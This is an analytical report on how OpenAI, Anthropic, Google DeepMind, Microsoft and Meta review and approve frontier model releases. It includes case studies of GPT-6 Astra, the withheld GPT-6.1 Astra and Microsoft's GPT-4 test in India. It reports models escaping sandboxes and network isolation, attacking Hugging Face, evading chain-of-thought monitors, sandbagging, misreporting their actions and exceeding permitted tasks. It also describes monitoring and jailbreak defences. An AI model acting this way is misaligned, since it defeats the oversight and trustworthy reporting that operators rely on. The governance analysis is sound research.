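The SAG sends all its recommendations to OpenAI Leadership, which makes every final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG's participation, and OpenAI says the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The SAG can ask for more tests, but the chief executive can approve the release while they are still running.

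| Question under the April 2025 framework | Who answers it | Who can set the answer aside |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework cover this deployment? | The SAG, if the case is unclear | Nobody by name, but OpenAI Leadership may act without the SAG |
| Has the model reached High or Critical? | The SAG, from the Capabilities Report | OpenAI Leadership, when it decides on the release |
| Are the safeguards sufficient? | The SAG, from the Safeguards Report | OpenAI Leadership, which may accept the remaining risk |
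| Should the release go ahead? | OpenAI Leadership | The board |
| Should the framework change? | OpenAI Leadership, on the SAG's recommendation | The board |

The SAG's advice has more weight than the appendix on decision-making suggests, because some findings trigger fixed rules. Once the SAG concludes that a model has reached High, OpenAI's policy forbids deploying it without sufficient safeguards. An executive who wants to deploy against the group's advice must then dispute the finding or claim that the safeguards are sufficient. The power to accept remaining risk makes the second option easy, because OpenAI has set no general limit on how much risk the chief executive may accept.

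OpenAI Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which Leadership can renew. The chair makes the group's final decisions where needed, so a finding may express only the chair's judgement when members disagree. The framework does not bar members from reviewing work from their own departments. Schuett and colleagues warn that members of an internal board have little protection. This applies with some force here, because Leadership can decline to renew the term of a member who displeases the chief executive.

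OpenAI has committed to documenting the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, except where the information is highly sensitive. Staff can therefore notice when executives override the group, and OpenAI's policy on raising concerns gives them a way to complain if they think an override broke the rules. OpenAI promises to tell the public only the scope of the tests, the results, its reasoning for the deployment decision and any other information that was decisive, so outsiders may not learn whether the SAG agreed with a release.

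### The board committee

OpenAI's board created the SSC in May 2024 and included the chief executive, Sam Altman, who would therefore have helped oversee his own decisions. He left the committee that September. The board then made it independent, with Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, and gave it authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

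OpenAI's April 2025 framework described the committee's role more loosely. The SSC can see the process, review decisions and require reports from OpenAI Leadership, while the board has the power to reverse a decision or order a different course. Six months later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI before letting it reorganise its business. Under those commitments, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's thresholds would permit the release. This partly answers Schuett and colleagues' doubt that a company can make an internal board's decisions legally binding, since state officials now have an agreement to enforce.

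It is unknown whether the committee has ever used the power. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. A committee that had never halted a release might be inactive, or executives might have settled its objections before it had to vote. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, joined the committee in September 2026.

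A release goes ahead unless the SSC steps in, so the committee's effect depends on how often it looks closely. Suppose that six unsafe models get past the executives and that the committee would stop 70% of those it examined properly. On average, 1.8 would reach the public if it examined all six, and 5.2 would if it examined one in five. The committee also gets its information from the people it oversees. The SAG reports to OpenAI Leadership, and the SSC can demand reports from OpenAI Leadership, but the framework provides no direct line from the SAG to the SSC. If the committee reads only the executives' account of the SAG's finding, it will find it hard to notice an error that the executives share or a reservation that they left out.

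Later documents kept this structure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice, refers readers to the 2025 appendix for how the company decides on deployments. It defines the risks it covers more broadly, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. It also commits OpenAI to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, informed by the SAG's recommendations. Material changes to the document go to the SSC. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the document on 28 May.

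eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said it was doing so because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out in the framework.

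### GPT-6 Astra: delay, then a restricted release

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. Events outside the review process had already slowed its development. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the internal deployment of an experimental model designed to work on its own for long periods. The model kept looking for ways around its restrictions and in one case posted publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, although its instructions allowed it to use only Slack, a messaging service. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reported that OpenAI later resumed limited internal deployment. Whatever review came before the original deployment, OpenAI found the problem only after staff had begun using the model.

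In the same month, OpenAI agents working on a cyberattack test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. In response, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research computers, then restored more limited access and checked workloads one at a time. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer.

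On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. It extended its strictest monitoring to every use of the model that involved tools. Help Net Security describes a system that inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. Cases that look like a breach of a critical security boundary go to safety, security and research staff, who are meant to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

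Under the 30-minute rule, an activity should stop if the monitoring staff have not finished their work, whereas a release can go ahead before the SAG has finished its work. Stopping one training job costs far less than postponing a product, which may be why OpenAI made stopping the default for monitoring.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards of a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in August the update was still under way. Some Astra training and testing continued where the computing environment met new security requirements, while many other workloads stayed on hold. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was Critical and set out the safeguards the company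 thought such a model needed. It did not mention a new edition of the framework.

Because the finding and the safeguards appeared on the same day, the halt rule never clearly applied. In OpenAI's favour, it tightened its controls weeks before it had firm evidence. But OpenAI wrote in its May governance document that it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had reached it. Had it done the same with Astra, the halt would have begun on 7 August. Neither fact shows who decided how to classify Astra, although under the framework the SAG determines whether a model has crossed a threshold.

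The evidence for the Critical finding came in the order the framework sets, with automated tests before expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the published test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built another from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert assessments, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

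OpenAI was less clear about what would count as sufficient safeguards. Under the framework, staff choose how to measure each safeguard and the level it must reach. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's refusals, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not give the level that Astra had to reach. The improvement is large, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would get through at least once about 59% of the time. This figure overstates the danger, because OpenAI has further defences behind the refusals, including automated filters and restrictions on accounts it considers risky. Even so, a refusal rate cannot settle whether to release a model unless somebody has set the level it must reach.

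To check whether Astra might act against its instructions, OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models the hardest tasks from the original evaluation and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra attempted none.

OpenAI released the model on 3 September. At first, it let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, and it planned to widen access for defenders later. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) had reported this arrangement before the launch. The company also added monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety work, told reporters that the measures might "sometimes slow,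 pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported, however, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers and that OpenAI's monitors read, and was less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI said that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. It regards the model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring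 as an additional layer.

That is a reasonable position, but two days earlier OpenAI had cited monitoring, among other safeguards, as grounds for release. A preliminary body might have accepted the argument, asked for other tests or wanted the public to have fewer tools. OpenAI has not published the body's view on this point, which would be the most informative part of its advice.

Compared with a launch without review, Astra's release came later and with conditions. OpenAI acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release but did not give the original date, so outsiders cannot measure the delay. They also cannot attribute these changes to the SAG. Any management would have tightened security after the Hugging Face break-in, and an executive might have restricted access to dangerous features after reading the test results alone. According to The Free Press Journal, however,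 OpenAI said its new measures were not solely a response to the break-in.

OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is almost exactly the finding that the framework assigns to the SAG. But it attributed this conclusion only to "we", and mentioned neither the SAG nor the SSC in that post or in the safety summary it published at launch. The wording suggests that somebody made the formal finding, but it is equally compatible with a unanimous SAG, a divided one, and executives who reached the conclusion themselves.

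### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that did not happen

On 28 September, less than four weeks after the launch, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* covered the decision. Internal tests had found the new model more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that in some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. It sometimes turned to outside tools or services where doing so could be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

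The model had also improved by giving up on tasks less often. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the two changes as a trade-off between staying within limits and persisting when a task becomes difficult. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* quotes her saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and its reports to users. OpenAI did not disclose whether it would keep testing the model internally. Digital Trends reported that the company planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, so OpenAI withheld this version but will probably release the product in another form.

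This is the clearest known case of OpenAI stopping a scheduled release. It is weaker evidence that a preliminary body changed the outcome, because the chief executive had his own reasons to reach the same decision. A model that acts without permission and then misreports what it did is a poor product to sell to businesses. OpenAI had also stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it investigated an agent in training that had got through a gap in its network restrictions, so an October launch would have been difficult even if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed every test. In addition, OpenAI's developer conference was due the next day, after a summer of bad news about its agents.

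Jain spoke of the company's safety and alignment bar, which may differ from the bar in the Preparedness Framework. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for three dangers, which do not include deceiving users or exceeding permissions. It covers these indirectly, because any model at High or Critical needs a report on its safeguards against misalignment, and one claim the report can rest on is that the model reliably follows instructions. If GPT-6.1 was as capable at cyberattacks as Astra, the SAG should have seen such a report. But Jain's team could also have judged the model unfit before any report was ready. The SAG's record would then contain nothing, and a sponsor's withdrawal would look the same from outside.

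OpenAI released Astra although it was better than its predecessor at hiding its reasoning under adversarial conditions, but withheld GPT-6.1 because it was worse at respecting limits and reporting its actions. The cases plausibly differ, since a model that evades monitoring when a tester tells it to is less alarming than one that disobeys unprompted. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark for either property, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard in both cases or raised it between the two decisions. The coverage of GPT-6.1 also did not report a recommendation by the SAG or a decision by the SSC.

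### Reviews at each stage of a model's life

OpenAI's 2025 framework was built mainly around the moment of deployment, but most of the company's trouble in 2026 came from models in testing, training or internal use. On the day the press reported the decision on GPT-6.1, OpenAI proposed to move the review earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI, which was still writing the rules, called a full safety case an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is harder for engineers to predict than in aviation or nuclear power.

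OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes a more settled arrangement, in which a model must pass a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI keeps the model in isolated environments. Before and during internal deployment, staff test its alignment and watch its behaviour closely. External deployment adds protections against large-scale misuse. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an account of the post by the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the safety cases require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI accepts that they slow its releases.

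The post also disclosed that the September halt followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model in training used a fault in the system that translates internet addresses to get past its network isolation. The model gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that the halt lasted 11 days. OpenAI has since built what it calls a Control Room, which can cut off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It is part of the computing infrastructure, so research teams do not have to build their own controls.

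When a model is reviewed at every stage, the sponsor has less at stake in each review. Heron's six reviewers first saw the model after the launch date was fixed, when a repeat test would have made the company miss that date. A review before a training run could have identified the untested filter months earlier, when it was easy to fix. However, a reviewer who has approved a model at three earlier stages may find it awkward to object at the fourth. Staff who read successive versions of the same safety case are also likely to repeat their errors, so their later approvals add little.

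At the launch of Astra, OpenAI had already mentioned a "blocking" alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use. This is binding screening, because failing the test stops the model without a recommendation to anyone. The test's strength depends on who sets the pass mark and who may waive it.

The SAG's role in the new arrangement is less certain. OpenAI says its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, under the SSC's oversight. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG reviewed every covered deployment. "May" could reflect the larger number of reviews, most of them too routine for senior staff. It could also mean that the safety teams now choose which questions go to the SAG, much as Naver's working group chooses which issues reach its board.

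Outsiders may learn more about how these bodies have worked. OpenAI has given four outside evaluators access to some internal systems and documents, and in November California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state says were dozens of similar incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general's allegation that OpenAI's culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI does not give outsiders its SAG records, but it has promised in its framework to keep them, and a court could order it to produce them.

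## Who reviews and who decides at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

At OpenAI, the chief executive can overrule the staff group that first reviews a model. Four of its largest competitors divide the work differently. Microsoft and Anthropic published new rules in February 2026, and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta did so in April. In the table, "2025" marks an answer from rules the company has since replaced.

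| Company | Who reviews first | Who decides | Can the decider overrule the first review? | What the company records | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff experts, with comments from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Yes | Risk Report, comments and decision | Covered, but the published analysis may come afterwards |
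| Google DeepMind | Staff who test the model and assess the remaining risk | An "appropriate governance function" | Yes, if the two are separate | Risk assessment, plus a safety case at the higher thresholds | High-risk uses only, and not for misuse dangers |
| Microsoft | Testers, in two steps | Designated senior executives (2025) | Not on paper, if the risk rating stays high | Methods, results and doubts about the tests | Tests begin during training |
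| Meta | Leaders from several disciplines (2025) | A leadership team (2025) | Yes (2025) | Safety report on the model | Some tests of models not meant for release (2025) |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee, under a board committee's oversight | Yes | The group's decisions and reasoning | Agents that are a large advance |

### Anthropic: two people decide, and sometimes two more bodies must agree

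Anthropic's review centres on a Risk Report instead of a committee. Staff experts write the report under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. It describes the dangers of Anthropic's models, the safeguards against them, and why the company thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Colleagues check the report for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The report and comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make the final judgement on the risk assessment and any resulting deployment plans.

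The deciders receive the comments with the report, so they can read objections that the drafters did not accept. But Anthropic has no standing group that must reach its own finding, so the chief executive can disagree with many comments without overriding a finding. Even with complete records, no one could calculate an override rate.

The officer approves deployment decisions, settles unclear points in the policy and receives staff reports of possible breaches. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which assessed an earlier version of the policy, found it unclear whether the officer was meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. Read literally, the current policy requires both people's approval, which would give the officer a veto. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree, or who may dismiss the officer. If an employee's complaint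 concerns the officer, at least one director must be able to receive it.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. Both must approve the Risk Report, however, when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on *marginal risk*, the argument that its own models add little to a danger that other developers' models already pose. Heron's sponsor made a less careful version of this argument when she told the executives about a competitor's launch. The extra approvals make sense because executives under competitive pressure are likely to find the argument persuasive. But someone has to judge whether the case rests largely on marginal risk, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two officers whose decision would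 go to the board.

The exception became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The company had previously promised to hold the risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a *highly capable* model, roughly one that could replace its research staff or greatly speed up AI progress. It also promises to delay if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause, which leaves the choice to the same two people.

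The timing of the reports also limits what they can change. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis. If only its own staff use the model, the analysis is due within 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones. Employees may have been using it all that time. In the next Risk Report, the company must review the internal deployments made since the last one, explain how it made each decision, and consider whether that decision still looks reasonable. If these explanations are candid, outsiders will learn something about the company's reasoning.

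Outside reviewers also become involved late. Anthropic must commission an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. According to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes to the policy, the Trust gained the power in April to request a review in other cases and to approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer have normally made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may later require this.

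The same log documents one determination in some detail. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Anthropic mentioned no delay or limit on access in the announcement and did not give the views of the staff who made the assessment, so it is unclear from the announcement whether any of them wanted a different outcome.

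In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step. It judged the added risk minimal and extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. That may well be right, but the breach led to a looser rule. Under the current policy, an outside firm also checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

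### Google DeepMind: approval from an unnamed body

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may externally deploy a model that reaches one of its capability thresholds "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Staff first develop safeguards, test them and assess the remaining risk. For the higher thresholds, which concern severe harm, they must also write a safety case. The April edition added lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe.

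On paper, a refusal is final, but whether the screening is binding depends on who makes up the governance function, which Google DeepMind does not specify. The governance section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating problems. A safety council separate from the product leaders can block a sponsor's launch, but if the function consists of the executives who want the launch, the company has only one stage of judgement, with staff supplying the evidence. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

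Google DeepMind's referral rule includes a safety margin. Staff set an *alert threshold* to warn them if a model could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. A new frontier model must have a full assessment before its first external release, but later versions need one only if they have gained meaningful abilities and the gain could undermine the company's reasons for thinking the risk acceptable. The staff who judge those two conditions therefore determine whether an update reaches the governance function at all. A low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, can also skip the full assessment if the governance function accepts the risk.

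Google DeepMind does not require anyone to accept the remaining risk of misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, before employees use a model, because it considers background checks and access limits sufficient against insiders. For models that might speed up AI research or evade human control, however, the governance function must approve high-risk internal uses in advance.

Google DeepMind can take competitors' models into account more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI can. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google DeepMind may count that as a reason to think its own release adds little risk of misuse. Staff weigh this as one of several factors, and the framework requires no special approval or announcement, so the people deciding may never have to discuss it separately.

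### Microsoft: a test that decides which models get a review

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with an OpenAI document, starts with a light test and follows it with a more resource-intensive one. The first test uses public-style benchmarks of general skills such as reasoning, planning and software engineering. Microsoft runs it during and after the first phase of training, after later training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically score below 70%, since a test that every strong model passes cannot tell them apart.

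Models that show frontier-level skills go on to a deeper assessment of specific dangers, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. Testers try to bring out the model's full abilities and rate each danger low, medium, high or critical. They must record their assumptions and doubts about the method. Experts who are independent of the team that built the model decide whether to bring in outside evaluators.

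A model that shows no warning signs in the benchmarks skips the deeper assessment, although Microsoft's general AI rules still apply to it. In Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy a project needs two approvals, but here a model needs only one, so a dangerous model gets through if either step misses it. If the deeper assessment alone would miss 30% of dangerous models and the benchmarks also miss 30%, with independent errors, 51% get through. If the benchmarks miss only 5%, 33.5% get through, a small increase over 30% in exchange for not having to examine every model closely. The design therefore depends on how well general capability predicts specific dangers. Microsoft considers general capability the most useful early signal for now and intends to test for the dangers more directly as methods improve.

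Microsoft's rule for the final step is stricter than OpenAI's, which lets the chief executive accept remaining risk. After adding safeguards, Microsoft rates the model again, and the rating must be low or medium. No executive has an explicit power to accept a high rating. If the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. It repeats this promise in its submission to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which companies describe how they manage AI risks.

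Under such a rule, a sponsor would do better to argue about the rating than about the release. The rating is open to argument because it can take into account how much a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. The 2025 edition gave authority over such risks to designated senior executives. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, Natasha Crampton. She introduces the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which describes a thorough revision of its internal AI standard. If her office or another independent office made the final decision on ratings, the pause rule would be much harder to evade.

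### Meta: a new framework on launch day

Meta replaced its earlier framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched its Muse Spark model. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a more rigorous Advanced AI Scaling Framework and a safety report on the model. According to Meta, the framework sets out the threats it considers, how it tests for them and the thresholds for deployment. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark extensively under the new framework before release.

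This is evidence of a review before deployment, but weak evidence that the review affected the decision. Because Meta published the thresholds on launch day, outsiders could not tell whether it had set them before the test results came in. Dated drafts of the thresholds would show whether it had.

Meta's 2025 framework partly described who takes part. Leaders from several disciplines reviewed the evidence, a leadership team decided, and Meta consulted outside experts "where relevant". Nobody had the specific task of arguing against a release.

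### How outsiders scored these arrangements

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, is the most detailed attempt to compare such frameworks. It covers the twelve companies that published one after promising to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The assessors scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Each criterion received one of seven scores from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), and firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

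| Score (%) | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 65 criteria | 34 | 20 | 18 | 21 | 33 |
| Governance as a whole | 49 | 12 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Rules for go/no-go decisions | 75 | 50 or more | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Executive risk officer | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Management risk committee | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Challenge to management | 25 | 10 or less | 10 or less | 25 | 50 |
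| Internal audit | 25 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The companies explained how they make decisions much better than they explained who may object. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on go/no-go rules, while seven scored 10% or less on challenge to management. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every point would have scored 75%. Most of the missing provisions therefore already exist somewhere in the industry, so cost or a reluctance to give up discretion is a likelier explanation for their absence than technical difficulty.

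The scores depend heavily on what the assessors chose to count. SaferAI placed Meta one point above Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on written commitments, since other ratings also consider published research and reports on individual models. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

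A score based on a company's documents doesn't show what happens in its review meetings. OpenAI received 90% for having an advisory committee, and would have received the same score if executives had rejected every recommendation the committee made. The assessors acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it writes down, and cite the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its framework had promised. They also checked only whether a process existed, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well on thresholds set too high to catch anything.

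All four companies have since replaced the editions that SaferAI scored. Anthropic's current policy would probably score higher on outside review, but its looser promises about delay might lower its score elsewhere. Google DeepMind's new paragraph on governance names no committee or officer, so it would probably add little to the company's score. The current frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft describe procedures but give no example of a release that the first reviewers changed.

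### What the law adds

Two laws now give companies' safety frameworks some legal weight. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose *systemic risk*, its term for large-scale danger. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets criteria for risk management. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. It allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

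Neither set of rules, as the study describes them, gives a first review body a veto. California's law enforces whatever each company has promised. Google DeepMind would plausibly violate it by releasing a dangerous model before its governance function had accepted the risk, but OpenAI's chief executive could reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice without violating it, because OpenAI's framework allows him to. Companies can also choose which documents contain their promises. Anthropic handles legal requirements in separate documents, so a fine for skipping the Trust's approval might depend on whether those documents also include the rule.

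This gives companies a reason to keep screening advisory. A developer that makes its reviewers' findings binding risks fines that a competitor with vaguer commitments would avoid.

The law has had a clearer effect on which models get tested. Microsoft runs its benchmark screen on any model covered by the frontier rules of the EU, California or New York, so if legislators extend those rules to more models, Microsoft's screen will cover them too.

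## Proposals that never reached the board: GPT-4 in India and US pathogen research

A first review can affect only the proposals that reach it. The earlier example of two binding reviews assumed that every proposal went through both, which left an average of 1.8 unsafe releases per 100 proposals. If sponsors release one unsafe model in ten without any review, the average rises to 3.6. If they release one in five this way, it rises to 5.4, almost as many as when a single body reviews everything.

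Failures to send a proposal to the review board rarely become public. There is some evidence about two referral rules, one that Microsoft and OpenAI wrote for new AI models and one that the US government wrote for experiments on dangerous pathogens.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, two years before AI companies began to publish safety policies. Microsoft (2023) described the board in an October statement for the British government's AI safety summit. The companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably meant its use in a product. Staff prepared detailed documents for the board on how they had found, measured and reduced the model's risks, with results from adversarial testing and outside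 evaluators where appropriate. The review also looked for abilities that the developers did not yet know about.

Microsoft then ran a second review, which examined the model inside a particular product, where engineers could add safeguards and measure their effect. A model intended for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was therefore meant to pass the joint board and then Microsoft's own review.

When Microsoft described the board, it did not disclose the thresholds, who judged whether a model had reached one, or what happened if only one company wanted to go ahead. It did say that the board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. That can be true even if people outside the two companies were using GPT-4 before the board approved it.

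### The test in India

In late 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India, before the model's release and without the joint board's approval. Windows Central, summarising a Wall Street Journal account, reported that an independent member of OpenAI's board of directors learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting. Sam Altman, the chief executive, attended that meeting. He had not told the directors about the test, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey.

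Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told The New York Times that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The company later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The denial may have been an honest mistake, but that would mean Microsoft's press office could not easily find out which model its customers had been using.

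The test came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, accused it of betraying its nonprofit mission. On 7 May his lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reported her view that the company had failed to uphold its safety processes in India. She did not claim that the model was dangerous, but said the precedent mattered because people need to know that safety processes "are being followed reliably".

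Her argument holds up even if the Indian test harmed nobody. A team that skips a review because it is confident a model is safe has made the judgement the board existed to make. If the model proves harmless, the team will have more reason to trust its own judgement next time, though nobody will have checked whether that judgement was good or lucky.

An engineer on the team could sincerely have seen a limited test in one country as part of the safety work and not as a release that needed approval. Microsoft listed gradual release among its safeguards for Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, because problems that appear with a small group of users can be fixed before a wider launch. The rule covered a model's "first release", but Microsoft's public description didn't make clear whether a live experiment on unsuspecting users counted. A referral rule needs to settle that in advance,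 since almost every launch starts small.

In the exchange described in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, OpenAI's lawyers mostly challenged the importance of Campbell's account of India, not the account itself. They got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that OpenAI's general answer to the lawsuit was that Musk mainly wanted to damage a competitor. Both points may be right, but neither affects whether the board should have seen the model first.

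### Approvals that the directors heard about second-hand

OpenAI's directors could not attend the joint board's reviews and relied on others to report its findings. In the winter of 2022, according to Hagey, Altman told them that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, later learned that it had approved only one.

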